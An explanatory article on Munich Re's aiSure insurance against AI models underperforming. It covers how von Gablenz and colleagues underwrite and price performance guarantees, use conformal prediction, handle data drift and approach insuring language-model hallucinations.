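# Michael von Gablenz on insuring AI model performance

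## Michael von Gablenz, Munich Re and the aiSure insurance

Michael von Gablenz is Head of Insure AI at Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurance companies). Munich Re also insures businesses directly, and the Insure AI team does so through a product called aiSure. It pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs worse than an agreed standard, for instance when a fraud detector misses more frauds than its maker promised.

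Von Gablenz argues for such insurance on the grounds that an AI model will give some wrong answers however carefully its makers build it, because it learns patterns from data and gives the answer those patterns make probable. He holds that an insurer can estimate how often the model will be wrong and set the premium accordingly.

### Role and career

Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, an undated interview on the company's website, introduces von Gablenz as an expert at Munich Re Specialty who has worked on AI risk and insurance since 2018. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists him as a contact in Palo Alto, California. Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, a white-paper page with a digest of press coverage, gives him the title "Dr." Neither Munich Re nor the press coverage describes his career before 2018 or names the field of his doctorate.

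More information is available about his predecessor, Michael Berger. Mplify's short biography, *Michael Berger*, lists a doctorate in finance, master's degrees in data science, business administration and philosophy, and jobs at Munich Re in Munich and London before he moved to Palo Alto in 2016.

Von Gablenz apparently took over from Berger between April 2025 and March 2026. Berger was head of Insure AI when Risk & Insurance interviewed him for *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024). He apparently still held the post in April 2025, the date of *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders* (2025), though this is a machine-generated podcast summary that misspells the team's name as "Ensure AI". The Financial Times quoted von Gablenz in December 2025. Lucas repeats the quotations in *AI makes mistakes?* and calls him only "an AI specialist". He was Munich Re's head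 of AI insurance by 16 March 2026, according to *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026), an AFP story in The Star.

So von Gablenz took over between April 2025 and March 2026, probably late in that period. Urosevic, in *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, reports on a Canadian conference at which Berger still had the title. The article is undated, but Berger spoke there of recent moves by American insurers to exclude AI losses, which Lucas also covers. Because the handover came late, much of the public explanation of how aiSure works comes from Berger, and it would be wrong to attribute his words to von Gablenz.

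### Premiums, underwriting and reinsurance

An insurance customer pays a fixed price, the premium, and in return the insurer takes on a loss that may or may not happen. Suppose 100 firms each face a 2% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, an expected loss of $20,000 per firm. An insurer that charges each firm $30,000 collects $3 million and expects to pay out $2 million, leaving $1 million for costs, profit and a reserve against a bad year. Before selling a policy, the insurer does the underwriting, which means it studies the risk, estimates the chance of a loss (here 2%), and decides whether to offer cover, on what terms and at what premium.

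The calculation works best when the 100 losses are largely independent, because the law of large numbers then keeps the average loss close to the expected one. According to Urosevic, Berger told the Canadian conference that this standard assumption does not hold for errors in AI output. One likely reason is that a flawed model makes the same mistake on every similar case until someone finds and corrects it, whereas a human clerk who misreads one form may read the next correctly. Munich Re hired mathematicians and statisticians straight from their doctorates to develop other methods.

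An ordinary insurer sets its premiums by forecasting its claims, and a reinsurer takes on part of the risk that the forecast is wrong. In Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, a 2024 interview, Berger presented aiSure as an extension of this idea. A reinsurer already judges how far an insurer's results may stray from what the insurer's own statistics predicted, and with aiSure it makes the same judgment about an AI model. The comparison explains why a reinsurer entered this business, although a new AI model has no equivalent of the decades of claims against which an insurer's forecasts can be checked.

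### From one anti-fraud policy to a range of covers

Munich Re says in its answers to customers that it issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) dates the launch of aiSure to the end of that year, calls it the first insurance of its kind, and reports that few customers bought it. Business picked up as more companies began using machine learning daily, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated team to expand it.

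Munich Re gives a slightly different account in its interview with von Gablenz, writing that its "dedicated Insure AI team" has underwritten these risks since 2018. Perhaps a handful of people wrote the first policies and only later became a department. There was not much to underwrite for several of those years.

Munich Re also says it first insured a large language model, a system that generates text, in 2019. That was three years before ChatGPT, and few businesses relied on such models then. The company is the only source for the date, and Berger did not identify the customer or the task when he repeated it to Computer Weekly.

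Prosiegel (2023), who led the underwriting of AI risks in North America, told an audience of actuaries in *Insuring AI* that by June 2023 the team was insuring both large corporations and start-ups around the world. Generative AI then widened the range of losses the team offered to insure. In 2024 Berger said his team was still working out with clients how to cover copyright infringement and discrimination. Both covers appear as products on sale in the customer answers that name von Gablenz as head.

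### Who buys aiSure, and for which losses

aiSure's first customers were vendors of AI models. Buyers often doubt that a young company's new model works, so the company can offer a performance guarantee, a promise to compensate them if the model misses a stated level of accuracy. But the guarantee only helps if the vendor can pay, and some vendors are small. MKIII, for example, which screens mortgage applicants for small lenders, has eleven employees. With aiSure, Munich Re reimburses the vendor for what it owes under the guarantee.

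Barker, one of the vendors in Munich Re's *aiSure*, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers pledge against loans. If a lender accepts an item at Barker's valuation and the valuation turns out to be wrong, Barker owes the lender the difference, and Munich Re covers Barker. Other *aiSure* vendors sell earthquake warnings, fraud checks for online shops and forecasts of which web domains will launch attacks.

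Companies that use AI in their own operations can buy a second type of cover for their own losses, including lost revenue and the cost of interrupted business. Munich Re gives the example of a carmaker that uses an AI model for the final quality check. If the model's error rate rises above an agreed threshold and substandard cars leave the factory, the insurance pays for the resulting loss.

Both vendors and users can buy a third type, which covers legal liability. It applies when someone sues over an AI model's output. For example, a job applicant might allege that screening software discriminated, or an artist might claim that a generated image is too close to a protected one. In the copyright case, the policy also pays legal costs. Munich Re lists regulatory fines among these liabilities, though many countries restrict insurance against fines.

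The public evidence for these three covers is uneven. Munich Re's product page presents eight client companies, all of them vendors, and no carmaker or hospital that has insured a model for its own use. Most of the eight work in fraud, lending, valuation or computer security, where an error soon shows up as a financial loss or a breach that someone can count. It is much harder to tell from this list how well the approach carries over to looser tasks, such as drafting advice.

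### How performance cover differs from older policies

A retailer's AI tool might order far too much stock, leaving the retailer with a warehouse full of goods it cannot sell. This can happen without anyone hacking anything or anyone outside the company suffering harm.

Cyber insurance would probably not help, because it mainly covers attacks and breaches of data or systems. Liability insurance pays when an outsider claims compensation from the policyholder, and no outsider is making a claim here. Professional errors cover, which protects a firm whose mistakes in its services cost a client money, might pay if the retailer pursued the tool's vendor and the vendor held such a policy. The retailer would have to show that the vendor was at fault, and the vendor might well dispute it.

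Performance cover avoids that argument. The parties agree beforehand on an error measure and the level above which the policy pays, so nobody has to prove negligence. Munich Re advertises that its policies "require no legal liability element", which fits the first two types of aiSure cover better than the third, because a lawsuit triggers the third. The company also describes the typical loss as frequent and small. Policies written for rare disasters are poorly suited to such losses, such as missed frauds at a bank, which hardly matter individually but do matter when there are ten thousand of them.

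These products are already starting to overlap. The Star reports that Founder Shield, an insurance broker, includes AI malfunction and hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact) in professional errors policies. For an extra charge, the cover can extend to the over-ordering case. Demand also only partly matches performance cover. When the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, asked companies about their concerns over generative AI, they most often named cybersecurity, followed by harm to customers and partners, then disruption of their own operations.

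### Silent AI cover

Many businesses may already have some insurance against AI errors without knowing it. Insurers wrote most existing policies before AI was in common use, so the wording neither includes nor excludes it. If an AI tool causes a loss of a kind the policy covers, the insurer may have to pay, although it never assessed that risk or charged for it. Insurers call this silent AI cover, after "silent cyber", their earlier discovery that they might have to pay for computer attacks under ordinary policies.

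Munich Re wrote in *Insuring liability for AI*, its announcement of an April 2026 seminar, that many lines of liability insurance cover AI risks, "seldom explicitly, more often tacitly". It named motor, product and directors' liability as the obvious ones, and professional indemnity and employment practices among the less apparent.

Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in two ways. Some now add exclusions, including "absolute" ones that apply to any loss related to AI. Others sell policies that explicitly cover AI errors. Sonal Madhok, an analyst, and Anat Lior, a law professor, expect policies to mention AI explicitly in the near future, according to The Star. In an undated announcement for another seminar, Munich Re said explicit cover for AI risks existed but was still sparse.

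As a reinsurer, Munich Re may end up paying part of the silent losses that other insurers pass on. It also sells aiSure, so it gains a potential customer each time an insurer excludes AI from an ordinary policy. Munich Re's white paper *Mind the Gap* finds that existing policies leave gaps in cover for AI failures, and the company has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells aiSure to fill those gaps.

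### What von Gablenz has said in public

The longest text in his own words is the undated company interview. In it he describes research with partners such as Oxford and Stanford on three problems: copyright infringement by image generators, errors that compound when several models interact, and statistical limits on how often a model fails. He advises business leaders to treat AI as "a risk management challenge". He also says that about 60% of chief executives hesitate to invest further in AI because they worry about liability and returns. The aiSure sales page opens with the same figure. He calls the hesitation healthy and recommends safeguards and insurance to overcome it.

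His press quotations are few and short. "The best AI model will always have a probability of making mistakes," he told the Financial Times in December 2025, as quoted by Lucas, and he added that Munich Re was comfortable with error rates "from very low to high" because the premium would reflect them. In March 2026 he told AFP much the same about errors and estimated that the AI insurance market could outgrow the cyber insurance market. The AFP story gives no date or sum for that estimate. The only figure alongside it is a Deloitte Center for Financial Services projection of up to $4.8 billion in AI insurance premiums worldwide by 2032.

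He also gave an interview to China Banking and Insurance News, and Munich Re summarises it in English. According to the summary, he thinks premiums can act as a "soft regulation" signal of model quality, and he predicts that AI insurance will follow cyber insurance from niche product to standard purchase. Apart from the quoted phrase, the wording is Munich Re's. The record also includes a research paper he co-authored.

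In all the interviews von Gablenz speaks as a seller of the product. His central claim, that no technical measure can remove AI errors altogether, also appears in the company's sales material, and Berger was making it in 2024. The claim is still credible, since most statisticians would accept it for any model that predicts under uncertainty. His forecast for the market and his confidence in covering almost any error rate call for more caution, because his employer profits if customers believe them.

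## How a performance guarantee for an AI model is insured and priced

Before an insurer can back a performance guarantee, it has to agree with the AI company on what counts as an error, how many errors are too many and what each one costs. Deighan and Diesinger (2025), in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, interviewed Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on Munich Re's Insure AI team, about how this begins. The company fills in a form about what the model does, what type it is and how the company measures its performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the people who built the model. Bärnreuther said the team still studied each case individually.

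### Choosing what counts as an error

In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, gives examples of performance guarantees. One might be that a property-valuation model's figure will fall within 10% of the final sale price, and another that a fraud detector will catch at least 98% of frauds.

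A performance guarantee often needs more than one measure. A fraud detector that flags every transaction catches all the fraud but is useless, so a sensible guarantee also limits false alarms. Bärnreuther described a solar panel monitoring company that promised to detect every fault and raise no false alarms, and Munich Re insured both parts of the promise.

In an example from Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with an AI model, and Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This standard is vaguer because someone has to judge how a human would have valued a house that no human valued. A fixed margin around the sale price avoids this problem, but only works for houses that sell.

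The agreement also limits where the company may use the model. According to Emerj, an AI research company, Berger said Munich Re works out these limits with the provider and does not guarantee performance outside them.

### Reviewing and testing the model

Munich Re describes a two-step review. Its staff first examine how the developer builds the model and look for ways it could fail. For example, the training data may not resemble the cases the model will handle, or the developer may be slow to notice a drop in accuracy. The staff also consider data drift, a change in those cases over time that can raise the model's error rate. They then use the model's past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform.

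Prosiegel said the team checks, among other things, how accuracy in those results varies over time, between groups of cases and under stress tests. Differences between groups matter because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a valuation model gets 1% of flats and 6% of houses wrong. If 80% of its cases are flats, the overall error rate is 2%. If the client expands into the suburbs and half the cases become houses, the rate rises to 3.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

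For this analysis, the insurer needs past predictions matched with actual outcomes. Bärnreuther said this data was easy to get for credit-card fraud, which produces thousands of cases a day, and hard to get for copyright infringement. A young company without customers can instead run its model on old cases that the model was not trained on.

### An invented pricing example

Lucas reports that von Gablenz said the premium would reflect a model's error rate. The following invented example illustrates this.

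A model will value 10,000 homes in a year, and the insurer expects it to get 200 of them (2%) wrong. The policy pays €5,000 for each error above a 3% threshold, so it starts paying at the 301st error.

The number of errors will vary by chance. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so in about 95% of years the model will make between 172 and 228 errors. The probability of more than 300 is below one in a billion, so the cover would be worth almost nothing if the insurer could be certain of the 2% error rate.

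The insurer is therefore covering the risk that the 2% is wrong, either because the tests misjudged the model or because its error rate has drifted since. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 4%. At that rate, the model would make about 400 errors, 100 of them above the threshold, and the insurer would pay €500,000. The expected payout is 5% of that, or €25,000. The insurer adds its costs and a margin to get the premium.

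The 5% chance of future drift is the least certain number in this calculation because it is largely a judgment, whereas errors can be counted in a test. An underwriter who put the chance at 10% would double the expected payout.

The threshold also affects the price. If the policy paid for every error above 2%, chance alone would lead to payouts in roughly half of all years, and the expected payout would triple to about €77,000. Bärnreuther said the premium for the solar-panel cover likewise depended on whether the guarantee was set at 99% or 100%.

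A model with a high error rate, such as 10%, can still be cheap to insure if the insurer knows that rate well and the threshold is comfortably above it. Prosiegel called this insuring "errors above expectation".

The error rate matters much more under a second design that Berger described to Risk & Insurance, in which the policy pays from the first error. In the example, the expected payout would be €1 million at a 2% error rate and €2 million at 4%. The buyer would mostly be paying in advance for its own predictable losses.

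### Why the size of the test matters

Suppose the 2% estimate came from a test of 500 valuations, 10 of which were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from roughly 1% to 3.7%. At 3.7%, the model would make 370 errors in the year and the insurer would pay €350,000. A substantial underestimate is plausible, because a model with a true error rate of 3% would make 10 or fewer errors in such a test more than a tenth of the time.

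With 100 errors in 5,000 tests, the estimate is still 2%, but the plausible range narrows to about 1.6% to 2.4%, and the 3% threshold is well outside it. A company with the smaller test should expect to pay more or accept a higher threshold, even if its model is just as good. Emerj reports that Munich Re takes a similar approach, estimating a probability distribution for the chosen measure and using it to set the guaranteed level.

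These ranges are valid only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on. A bank that tested its model on 5,000 flats would still know little about how well the model values houses.

### Conformal prediction

In his interview with Munich Re, von Gablenz said the company's research uses conformal prediction to "statistically bound the failure probability" of AI models. Conformal prediction is a method that puts a range around a model's answer and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, a paper that von Gablenz co-wrote, state the guarantee as

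$$P(Y_{n+1} \in \hat{C}(X_{n+1})) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $X_{n+1}$ is a new case, $Y_{n+1}$ is its true answer, $\hat{C}$ is the range and $\alpha$ is the share of misses the user will accept. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the range must contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

Building the range requires old cases with known outcomes that the model did not learn from. Suppose there are 99 such cases, all homes that have since sold. The error for each home is the gap between the model's valuation and the sale price. If the 90th smallest error is €20,000, the range for a new home is the model's valuation plus or minus €20,000. If the new home is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so its sale price has a 90% chance of falling within the range.

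This argument works for any model and needs no assumption about how its errors are distributed, so von Gablenz calls the method "model- and data-distribution agnostic". But it does require the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Lin and colleagues warn that without exchangeability the ranges are often too narrow, and propose a correction for language models.

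The guarantee also holds only on average. A 90% range could contain the true value for 97% of flats but only 62% of houses. That may be acceptable to an insurer covering the whole portfolio, but it gives little assurance to someone selling a house.

### Munich Re's research on failure rates

An insurer needs to run this method in reverse, because the contract already fixes the range, for example 10% either side of the sale price, and the insurer wants to know how often the model's predictions will fall outside it. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) worked out how to do this for models that predict a number, in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*. The team came from Oxford and Munich Re and included Berger but not von Gablenz.

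The method finds the widest conformal range that fits inside the contract's range and uses that range's miss rate as the estimate of the failure rate. In the simplest case, this is almost the same as counting how many old cases fell outside the contract's range. The paper adds a proof that the basic version of the method does not understate the true failure rate on average, and a way to give old cases more weight when they resemble the new ones.

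The researchers tested the method on simulated data so they could determine the true failure rate accurately. The models had to predict a quantity that averaged about 85, and a prediction failed if it was off by more than 10. The researchers ran 100 trials for each set-up, using four types of model and datasets of 100 to 1,000 records. On average, the method overstated the failure rate, which an insurer would prefer to understating it.

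The researchers then made the new cases increasingly different from the old ones. When the difference was large, only the weighted versions avoided understating the risk. But the researchers gave those versions exact information about how the cases had changed, which an insurer would have to estimate.

Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, extended the method to models that sort cases into categories. On five image collections, they compared it with techniques that correct a model's stated confidence. The conformal method generally gave the best estimates on the three collections with fewer categories. A simpler technique, which groups predictions by the model's confidence and checks how often each group is right, did better on the other two.

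The conformal estimates almost always erred on the cautious side, but according to the paper, it is not yet clear whether anyone can prove that they must. Von Gablenz's claim that Munich Re can bound the failure probability of "multi-class classification algorithms" therefore goes further than this paper, which offers encouraging test results but no guarantee. If the estimates are too cautious, an insurer will also overstate the risk and charge too much.

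### Data drift

Prosiegel distinguished two kinds of data drift. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, as when a valuation model starts to receive more houses. In concept drift, the right answer for the same case changes, as when prices fall and a house that was worth €400,000 now sells for €350,000. The weighting in Singh and colleagues' paper corrects only for covariate shift, because it assumes that the relation between a case and its right answer stays the same.

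Yet concept drift seems to have caused the drift claims that Munich Re's staff have described. Bärnreuther told of an insured model that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of credit-card fraud. During the Covid lockdowns many ordinary customers began booking that way. The model raised more false alarms and missed more fraud, and the company could not retrain it quickly enough, which led to several small losses. Berger described a similar claim, possibly the same one, in which the client took a couple of months to restore the model's performance.

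Berger also mentioned a claim that arose purely by chance, when a fraud model was given more difficult cases than its training data had contained. Such a claim would be almost impossible in the invented example, so the real policy presumably had a threshold closer to the expected error rate or covered fewer cases. As of March 2024, Berger had not seen a loss caused by a data science team's mistake.

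Munich Re's proofs are therefore of limited use in estimating the 5% in the example. An underwriter has to judge how quickly the client's field changes and how quickly the client would notice the changes.

### Monitoring the model and paying claims

The parties keep comparing predictions with outcomes after the policy takes effect. According to Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, if a client's product relies on another company's model and that model gets worse, the insurer can raise the fee, change the threshold or pause the cover. A pause protects the insurer but leaves the client uninsured when errors become more likely, so buyers have reason to check when the policy allows one.

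When the model makes an insured error, the vendor's customer reports it with proof. The vendor pays the customer and then claims the money from Munich Re. Berger said the cover pays whatever the reason for the poor performance. Payment can be slow because the parties first have to find out whether the model was right. That may take weeks for card fraud, but a borrower can default years after the model approved the loan.

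### MKIII and the problem of recessions

MKIII's model predicts which borrowers will default. According to Munich Re's *Case Study*, it evaluates over 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on more than 5 million loan records. The insurance covers losses that MKIII incurs when the predictions are inaccurate. Co-founder Bryan Adler told the Financial Times that the main value for lenders was being able to hold less capital against their loans.

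Defaults also depend on the economy. Suppose the model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, but unemployment then rises sharply and 400 default. The model may still have judged the borrowers well, given the information available at the time.

Lucas reports that the insurance covers only defaults caused by "excess errors" in the model, and excludes those caused by interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. But Munich Re advertises its cover for MKIII as including data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior", and a recession shifts borrower behaviour. Berger says the cause does not matter, which also suggests that the cover is broader than Lucas reports.

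One possible explanation is that there are two policies. The "excess errors" definition comes from the head of Armilla, an insurance start-up that arranged separate cover for MKIII. Armilla AI (2025) says its warranty pays when the model's accuracy falls below thresholds Armilla has verified. But Munich Re also summarises the Financial Times article in the narrower terms, without noting any difference from its own cover.

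The parties have reasonable ways to separate the two causes. The insurer could compare MKIII's loans with similar loans that other lenders made without the model. If defaults doubled on those loans too, the economy is the more likely explanation. The parties could also agree on a formula that raises the expected number of defaults when unemployment rises. Or they could check whether borrowers the model rated risky still defaulted more often than those it rated safe, which should remain true in a recession if the model works.

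In PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2 Transcript* (2024), the underwriter Alexandra Matthews says she asks how a client can measure factors outside the AI's control, or whether the policy should exclude them. It is unclear from public descriptions which approach the MKIII cover takes. If the policy excludes recession losses, a lender that holds less capital because of the insurance will have to absorb those losses with less capital and no payout.

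### The Mosaic partnership

Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that the two companies launched a joint product in February 2026. It insures AI developers and vendors for up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic's cyber-insurance specialists underwrite and sell the policies, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analysis. Von Gablenz said the partnership brings aiSure's experience "to the reinsurance side". Previously, Munich Re had mostly sold aiSure through its own insurance companies.

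Mixides describes the cover as "parametric-like". A parametric policy pays a fixed sum when a measurement passes an agreed level, for instance when an earthquake reaches a certain magnitude, without anyone assessing the damage. Mosaic's policy similarly pays when the model's measured accuracy misses its target. But the amount depends on what the vendor owes its customer under the guarantee, as Bertram explained to The Royal Gazette.

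In the invented example, a €15 million limit would be ample because it would cover 3,000 errors above the threshold. If each wrong valuation cost €100,000 instead of €5,000, the limit would cover only 150, and an error rate of 5% would exhaust it.

Mosaic requires records of past predictions and outcomes before it offers cover, to check whether the promised accuracy is realistic. Bertram added that Munich Re already has claims experience with this kind of cover. He did not say how many claims there had been or what they cost. Those figures would help outsiders judge how well insurers estimate the risk of drift.

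## Insuring hallucinations and errors shared across language models

Von Gablenz makes the same case for insuring language models as for insuring fraud detectors. He told AFP, in a story carried by Digital Journal, that the risk of errors and hallucinations "cannot be fully avoided in any technical way", because "any statistical model has uncertainty in it". He made the same point about even the best model to the Financial Times, in a remark that Araullo (2026) also quotes in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. But a language model can answer "I don't know", which a valuation model usually can't do.

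### Whether hallucinations are unavoidable

The claim is trivially true in one sense. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a model that gives every possible string of words some probability will sometimes produce a false one. But the probability of a false string could be one in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to need insurance.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues proved that a well-fitted base model, meaning one trained only to imitate a large body of text, will produce errors even if the text contains none. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because that share is a good estimate of how often it will be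 asked for a birthday that wasn't in the text, and it can only guess at those.

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". As an example of a system that doesn't hallucinate, they describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Developers can also train a base model further so that it declines when unsure. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers have had little reason to do this, because nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

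They propose stating a penalty in the question. With a confidence target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is right with probability $p$ scores an average of $p - 9(1-p)$ points by answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9.

So uncertainty doesn't by itself make hallucinations unavoidable, and von Gablenz's reasoning skips a step. I still expect his conclusion to hold for any model built for general use. The database program avoids hallucinations because it contains so little information. A broad model has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct, and those estimates will sometimes be wrong. Even with perfect estimates, 9% of the answers it rates as 91% likely to be correct will be false.

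A hallucination rate that can never reach zero might still be greatly reduced, and an insurer cares much more about how far it can fall. If a chatbot can abstain, its performance guarantee also needs a minimum share of questions answered, because a chatbot that declined every question would meet any limit on false answers.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely used hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test behind it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets the model decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the rate as

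$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. As The Decoder explains, a high rate therefore indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance.

In autumn 2026 the company reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model it tested, and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that out of 1,000 questions Carbon got about 586 right and 46 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. A model with as many correct answers but Astra's rate would have got about 211 wrong.

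Hallucination rates have fallen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025. At that time, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so old and new scores aren't strictly comparable, but that probably explains little of the change because easy questions produce few wrong answers. Not every release brings an improvement, though. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder.

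The figure also depends heavily on who measures it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. Within days, Artificial Analysis published a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The two measurements presumably used different questions and definitions. A policy that promised a "hallucination rate below 5%" without naming the test could easily lead to a lawsuit.

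### Why text is harder to insure than a classifier

A bank usually finds out later whether a payment its fraud detector cleared was fraudulent, but often no later event shows whether text from a language model was correct.

It may be unclear what counts as false. The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong* recounts how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that didn't exist. That error was easy to identify because the airline's real policy was written down. If the chatbot had instead described a real discount correctly but left out the deadline for claiming it, the customer would still have lost money, even though every sentence was true.

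Someone also has to judge the answers, and when hallucinations are rare, even a small error rate in judging can greatly distort the count. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 20 of them (2%) are false. A judge who catches all 20 but also wrongly marks 2% of the 980 true answers as false will report about 40 hallucinations, or 4%. If the policy pays above 3%, the judge's mistakes will trigger a payout. Companies often use a second language model as the judge because human experts are expensive, and Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes accept a confident wrong answer, which would make the count too low.

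The questions customers ask a chatbot change after it is tested. A company may test its chatbot on questions about returns and refunds, then launch a product six months later that prompts questions nobody tested.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They mapped 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 AI threats and judged that hallucination meets all six of their criteria for an insurable risk, including that insurers can assess how likely and how costly the losses are. But they worked from public marketing material, and one of their reasons is that several insurers already quote a price, which insurers can do even for a risk they measure badly.

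### Munich Re's method for generative AI

Munich Re described its own approach in the white paper *Insuring Generative AI*, published in mid-February 2024 according to Carrier Management (2024). The paper lists Bärnreuther as the underwriting contact and doesn't mention von Gablenz, so the method is best attributed to the company.

Munich Re narrows the model's job until a hallucination resembles an ordinary classification error. The insurer and the developer evaluate the model on a single task. The developer restricts what users can ask about and in what format, and the two sides define in writing what counts as a hallucination. There need not be one correct answer, since they can compare a numerical encoding of the model's answer with an encoding of the expected one. Different wordings of the same answer can then both pass.

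The developer then tests the model on a representative sample of permitted questions. Where the data is too sensitive for that, as in medicine or law, Munich Re suggests continuous testing with human feedback. The insurance pays if the model misses the agreed threshold and damage occurs. For products built on another company's model, Munich Re also requires closer monitoring, since the client doesn't control updates.

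This seems workable for a chatbot that answers warranty questions from a fixed manual. It is much less clear how it would work for a general office assistant, which people buy because they can ask it anything. The white paper is also ambiguous about the threshold. In one passage Munich Re treats any hallucination as underperformance, and in another it requires the model to miss an agreed performance measure. A chatbot that hallucinates in 2% of its 100,000 conversations a year would do so about 2,000 times, so the threshold would decide whether the policy pays for routine failures or only for rare ones.

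### Adapting an error guarantee to new questions

Lin and colleagues, including von Gablenz, address the problem of changing questions in a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Most of the work took place during Lin's internship at Munich Re. They adapt conformal prediction, the method described earlier for putting a range around a valuation, to multiple-choice questions, where it produces a set of options, such as {B, D}, that should contain the right answer 90% of the time.

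Suppose a company has law questions with known answers and wants to use its model on medical questions whose answers it doesn't have. The method works as follows:

1. A separate model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A classifier learns to tell from those numbers whether a question is legal or medical. If there are equally many of both, a law question that the classifier gives a probability $p$ of being medical gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. One about drug patents might have $p = 0.75$ and a weight of 3, and one about property boundaries $p = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.11.
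3. Each law question gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the language model gave to the right answer. The method finds a cut-off that covers 90% of the scores by weight, so the patent question counts 27 times as much as the boundary question. As a safety margin, the calculation includes an imaginary question with an infinitely bad score and as much weight as the heaviest real one.
4. For each medical question, the set includes every option that scores within the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, that means every option to which the language model gives a probability of at least 20%.

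The safety margin matters when the two fields have little in common. If only five law questions resemble medicine, and they and the imaginary question are weighted equally, the imaginary question has a sixth of the total weight. No finite cut-off can then cover 90%, so every set contains all the options. Such a set is useless to the customer, but an insurer can learn from it that the old test data is almost no guide to the new use.

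Lin and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, with six options per question. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open models. For every model, the sets from standard conformal prediction included the right answer well under 90% of the time on some pairs, and for several models they fell short of 90% on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median rate for every model and helped most where the shortfall had been worst. Its sets had to be somewhat larger to include the right answer more often.

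Lin and colleagues prove that coverage after the correction is at least 90% minus a gap, which depends on how differently the model's scores behave on the old and new questions. The company can't measure this gap because it doesn't have answers to the new questions. The method also needs a batch of the new questions in advance, and an insurer may not have one until customers start asking them.

### Open-ended text and agents

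A multiple-choice question has one right answer on a short list, but a chatbot's reply has no such list and might contain ten claims, two of them false and another misleading. Lin and colleagues say that open-ended text will need new tests and new ways of scoring answers. Their scores also use the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, which some commercial providers don't release.

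The 90% applies to all questions together, so a chatbot that answers only when its set contains one option, and otherwise passes the question to a person, can be wrong more than 10% of the time. If half the sets contain one option and all the misses fall among them, 20% of the chatbot's answers will be wrong.

Agents carry out a series of actions, such as reading an email, changing an order and issuing a refund, so their work resembles the exam even less. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees next. The MMLU results don't show how often that happens or what it costs.

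### Accumulation risk

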